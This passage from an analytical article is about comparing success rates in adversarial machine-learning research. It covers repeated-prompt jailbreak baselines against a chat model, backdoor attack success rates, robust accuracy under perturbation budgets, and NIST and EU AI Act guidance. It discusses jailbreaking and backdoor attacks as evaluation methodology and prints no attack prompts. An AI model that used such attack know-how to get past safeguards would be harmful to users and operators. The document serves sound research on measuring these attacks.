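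Sending the same prompt repeatedly is a strong attack even without a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study reached 88%, with about 50 attempts per prompt. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 5-point gap is inexact. A jailbreak that uses many attempts should have to beat the same number of attempts with the unaltered prompt, much as backdoor attacks are compared with a clean-model baseline.

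Papers also use the same name for different ways of combining attempts. Suppose an attacker has three prompt templates, each of which works on a different 30% of requests. Trying all three works on 90% of requests, but the best single template works on only 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers call both figures "Top-1 ASR".

### What carries over to classifiers

An ordinary image classifier gives the same output for the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query. Each new attempt uses a different perturbation, random restart or photograph of the object. These attempts are seldom independent, because when one restart fails on an image, the next is more likely to fail too.

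Robust accuracy is also a special case because its definition allows the attacker every perturbation within the budget. More restarts bring the measured figure closer to the true value without changing that value. The number of attempts does change the true value if the threat model limits the attacker to, say, 20 queries, or if the defence makes random choices.

The judge matters less for classifiers, because a program can compare the network's answer with a stored label. But the stored label may no longer fit the attacked image, as with the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' human check. Errors counted on such images are false positives, like those a judge makes, and their number can differ between networks. A backdoored language model may need a judge, for example if the attacker wants harmful advice rather than a fixed phrase.

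Using the same procedure for both models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, which requires different tests in English and French but one definition of toxicity. In adaptive attacks, the tester likewise writes different code for each defence to estimate one quantity, accuracy under the best attack. DEEPSEC replayed identical perturbations on every defence and didn't estimate that quantity for any of them.

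These conditions do not apply to a test that only checks whether a network can fail. One valid adversarial image proves that it can, so no rate is needed.

### Which differences still allow a conclusion

For classifiers, two rates are comparable if they match on six points. A mismatch usually pushes the success rate in a known direction.

| Point to match | Difference that raises the success rate or leaves it unchanged |
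|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label counts, instead of one chosen label |
| Inputs counted | Images that the network already mislabelled count as successes |
| Baseline | Ordinary errors stay in the rate, instead of being subtracted |
| Budget | A larger ε in the same norm |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the network and the defence |
| Attempts | The attacker may try more often |

A larger budget, more knowledge and more attempts should raise an attacker's success rate, assuming the attacker makes the best use of them. If every mismatch between two evaluations favours the same attacker, the two rates can sometimes still rank the defences. For example, if a weak attacker beats defence P more often than a strong attacker beats defence Q, then P is the weaker defence against both attackers. The rates don't rank the defences if the mismatches favour different attackers, or if the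 better-equipped attacker has the higher success rate.

### Two defences at different budgets

The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The network trained with STAPS, a certified method, has 65.9% at 2/255. Both figures cover all test images and count any wrong label as a successful attack, so the main mismatch is the budget. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the STAPS network can't exceed 65.9% at 8/255, and the leading network's accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high as at 8/255. The leading network is therefore ahead at both budgets unless a future attack lowers its 73.71% by almost eight points.

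We can't use the same reasoning to rank STAPS against the IBP network, which has about 35% at 8/255, because STAPS has the higher figure but was tested against an attacker with a smaller budget.

The conclusion also depends on the baseline. Accuracy drops by 20.0 points for the leader at 8/255 and by 13.9 points for STAPS at 2/255. STAPS has the smaller drop but also faced the smaller budget, so we can't rank the networks by these drops, although we can by their accuracies.

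If two budgets use different norms, the robust accuracies measured under them have a fixed order only when one budget contains the other. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows every perturbation that an L∞ budget of 2.3/255 does, because changing all 3,072 colour values by 2.3/255 gives an L2 distance of 0.5. A network's robust accuracy at L2 0.5 is therefore a lower bound on its robust accuracy at L∞ 2.3/255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 each allow changes that the other forbids, so robust accuracy could be higher under either one.

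Comparing two rates also requires checking what each attacker knew and how many attempts each made. If one defence was tested with reused perturbations and the other with an adaptive attack with many restarts, the first defence's accuracy under attack may be much too high. That figure is still an upper bound, so it can show that the first defence is worse but not that it is better.

### Two backdoor attacks with different targets

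Suppose the paper on attack M reports an ASR of 95% with "deer" as the target, and the paper on attack N reports 90% with "cat". M appears stronger, but the full results might be these:

| | Target "deer" | Target "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack M | 95% | 80% |
| Attack N | 98% | 90% |

N is better on both targets, but each paper tested only one, and M's was easier. Differences of this size are realistic, since results for the clean-label version of BadNets varied even more between targets on CIFAR-100. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same objection to ranking a language model's weaknesses by topic, because the prompts for one topic may be harder than those for another.

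To compare two backdoor attacks, a researcher should run both on the same targets and source classes, exclude images of the target class, and subtract or report the clean-model baseline for each target. The comparison should also account for the attacker's budget (the number of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger in training and at test time) and knowledge (including whether the attacker can change labels or has seen the rest of the training data). The number of attempts matters too if the researcher tried many triggers and reported the best one. Choosing that trigger on the same test images used to calculate the final attack success rate makes the rate too high, so the researcher should choose it on a separate set of images.

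If only the targets differ, each paper still shows that its attack works on its own target, provided the ASR is well above that target's baseline, but the two results don't show which attack is stronger. Finding out which target is easier to attack requires using the same attack on each.

### A backdoor's ASR and a model's robust error

Both of these rates describe successful attacks on a network, but they differ on all six points.

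| | Backdoor ASR | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The attacker's chosen label, in most attacks | Any wrong label |
| Inputs counted | Usually images from other classes | All test images |
| Baseline | A clean model's ASR on triggered images | The error rate on clean images |
| Budget | Poisoned data and the trigger | The largest change to each image |
| Knowledge and access | Influence over training, and control of the input | Usually full knowledge of the trained network, and control of the input |
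| Attempts | One trigger for every image | A new search for each image |

A backdoor ASR of 99% and a robust error of 50% on the same network don't make the backdoor twice as dangerous as adversarial examples, because the 99% applies only to an attacker who has already planted the backdoor and can add the trigger. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) treats risk as a combination of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Neither rate measures how likely an attacker is to have the necessary access or how much harm a wrong answer would do.

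The two rates are directly related in one case, when the trigger is small enough to fit within the perturbation budget. Every triggered image that gets the attacker's label is then also an image that some allowed perturbation causes the network to mislabel. If the ASR leaves out images of the target class, then for the same network and test set:

robust error ≥ ASR × share of test images counted

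For example, Dey and Islam's faint wave trigger fits within a budget of 8/255 and succeeded on 99.7% of truck images. Trucks make up a tenth of the test set, so the network's robust error at 8/255 is at least 9.97%. A trigger that fits within the budget and works on 99% of images from the nine classes other than its target would imply a robust error of at least 89%. An attack that gives a lower estimate must have failed to find the trigger.

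Certified accuracy sets an upper limit on ASR for triggers within the certified budget. If a ten-class network has a certified accuracy of 60%, at most 40% of test images can be mislabelled under any perturbation within that budget. ASR is measured only on the nine non-target classes, which make up 90% of the images, so it cannot exceed 40 ÷ 90, or 44%. The limit does not apply to a trigger outside the budget, such as the bright patch.

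### NIST's guidance

Vassilev and colleagues describe results on attacks and defences as "routinely incomparable", because papers use different assumptions and methods and the field lacks reliable benchmarks. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it. They also recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together and plotting each defence on a chart of the two. A defence is a clear improvement only if it gains on one measure without losing on the other.

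By that standard, neither MixedNUTS nor the leading single network on CIFAR-100 beats the other, because MixedNUTS has higher clean accuracy and the single network has higher robust accuracy. Such a chart is valid only if all the robust accuracies are measured under the same perturbation budget and with attacks of similar strength.

The guidance is voluntary. It also makes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, since that depends on the use.

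### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. But the article specifies no metric, attack, budget or minimum score. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

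The Act also uses "robustness" differently from the research literature. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its surroundings. The article treats deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, where it requires providers to address threats including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, where appropriate. A provider's "robustness" figure could therefore describe performance on noisy or faulty inputs without any attacker.

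These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the delay was partly due to late technical standards, but the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. A system on the market before its date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but separate rules apply to public authorities.

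The standards could supply the missing detail about metrics. The first one published for the Act covers quality management, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The German standards institute, DIN, still lists the part on accuracy and robustness as a draft in its catalogue entry for the *AI trustworthiness framework*. In August 2026, DIN also listed a new project for a part on accuracy alone.
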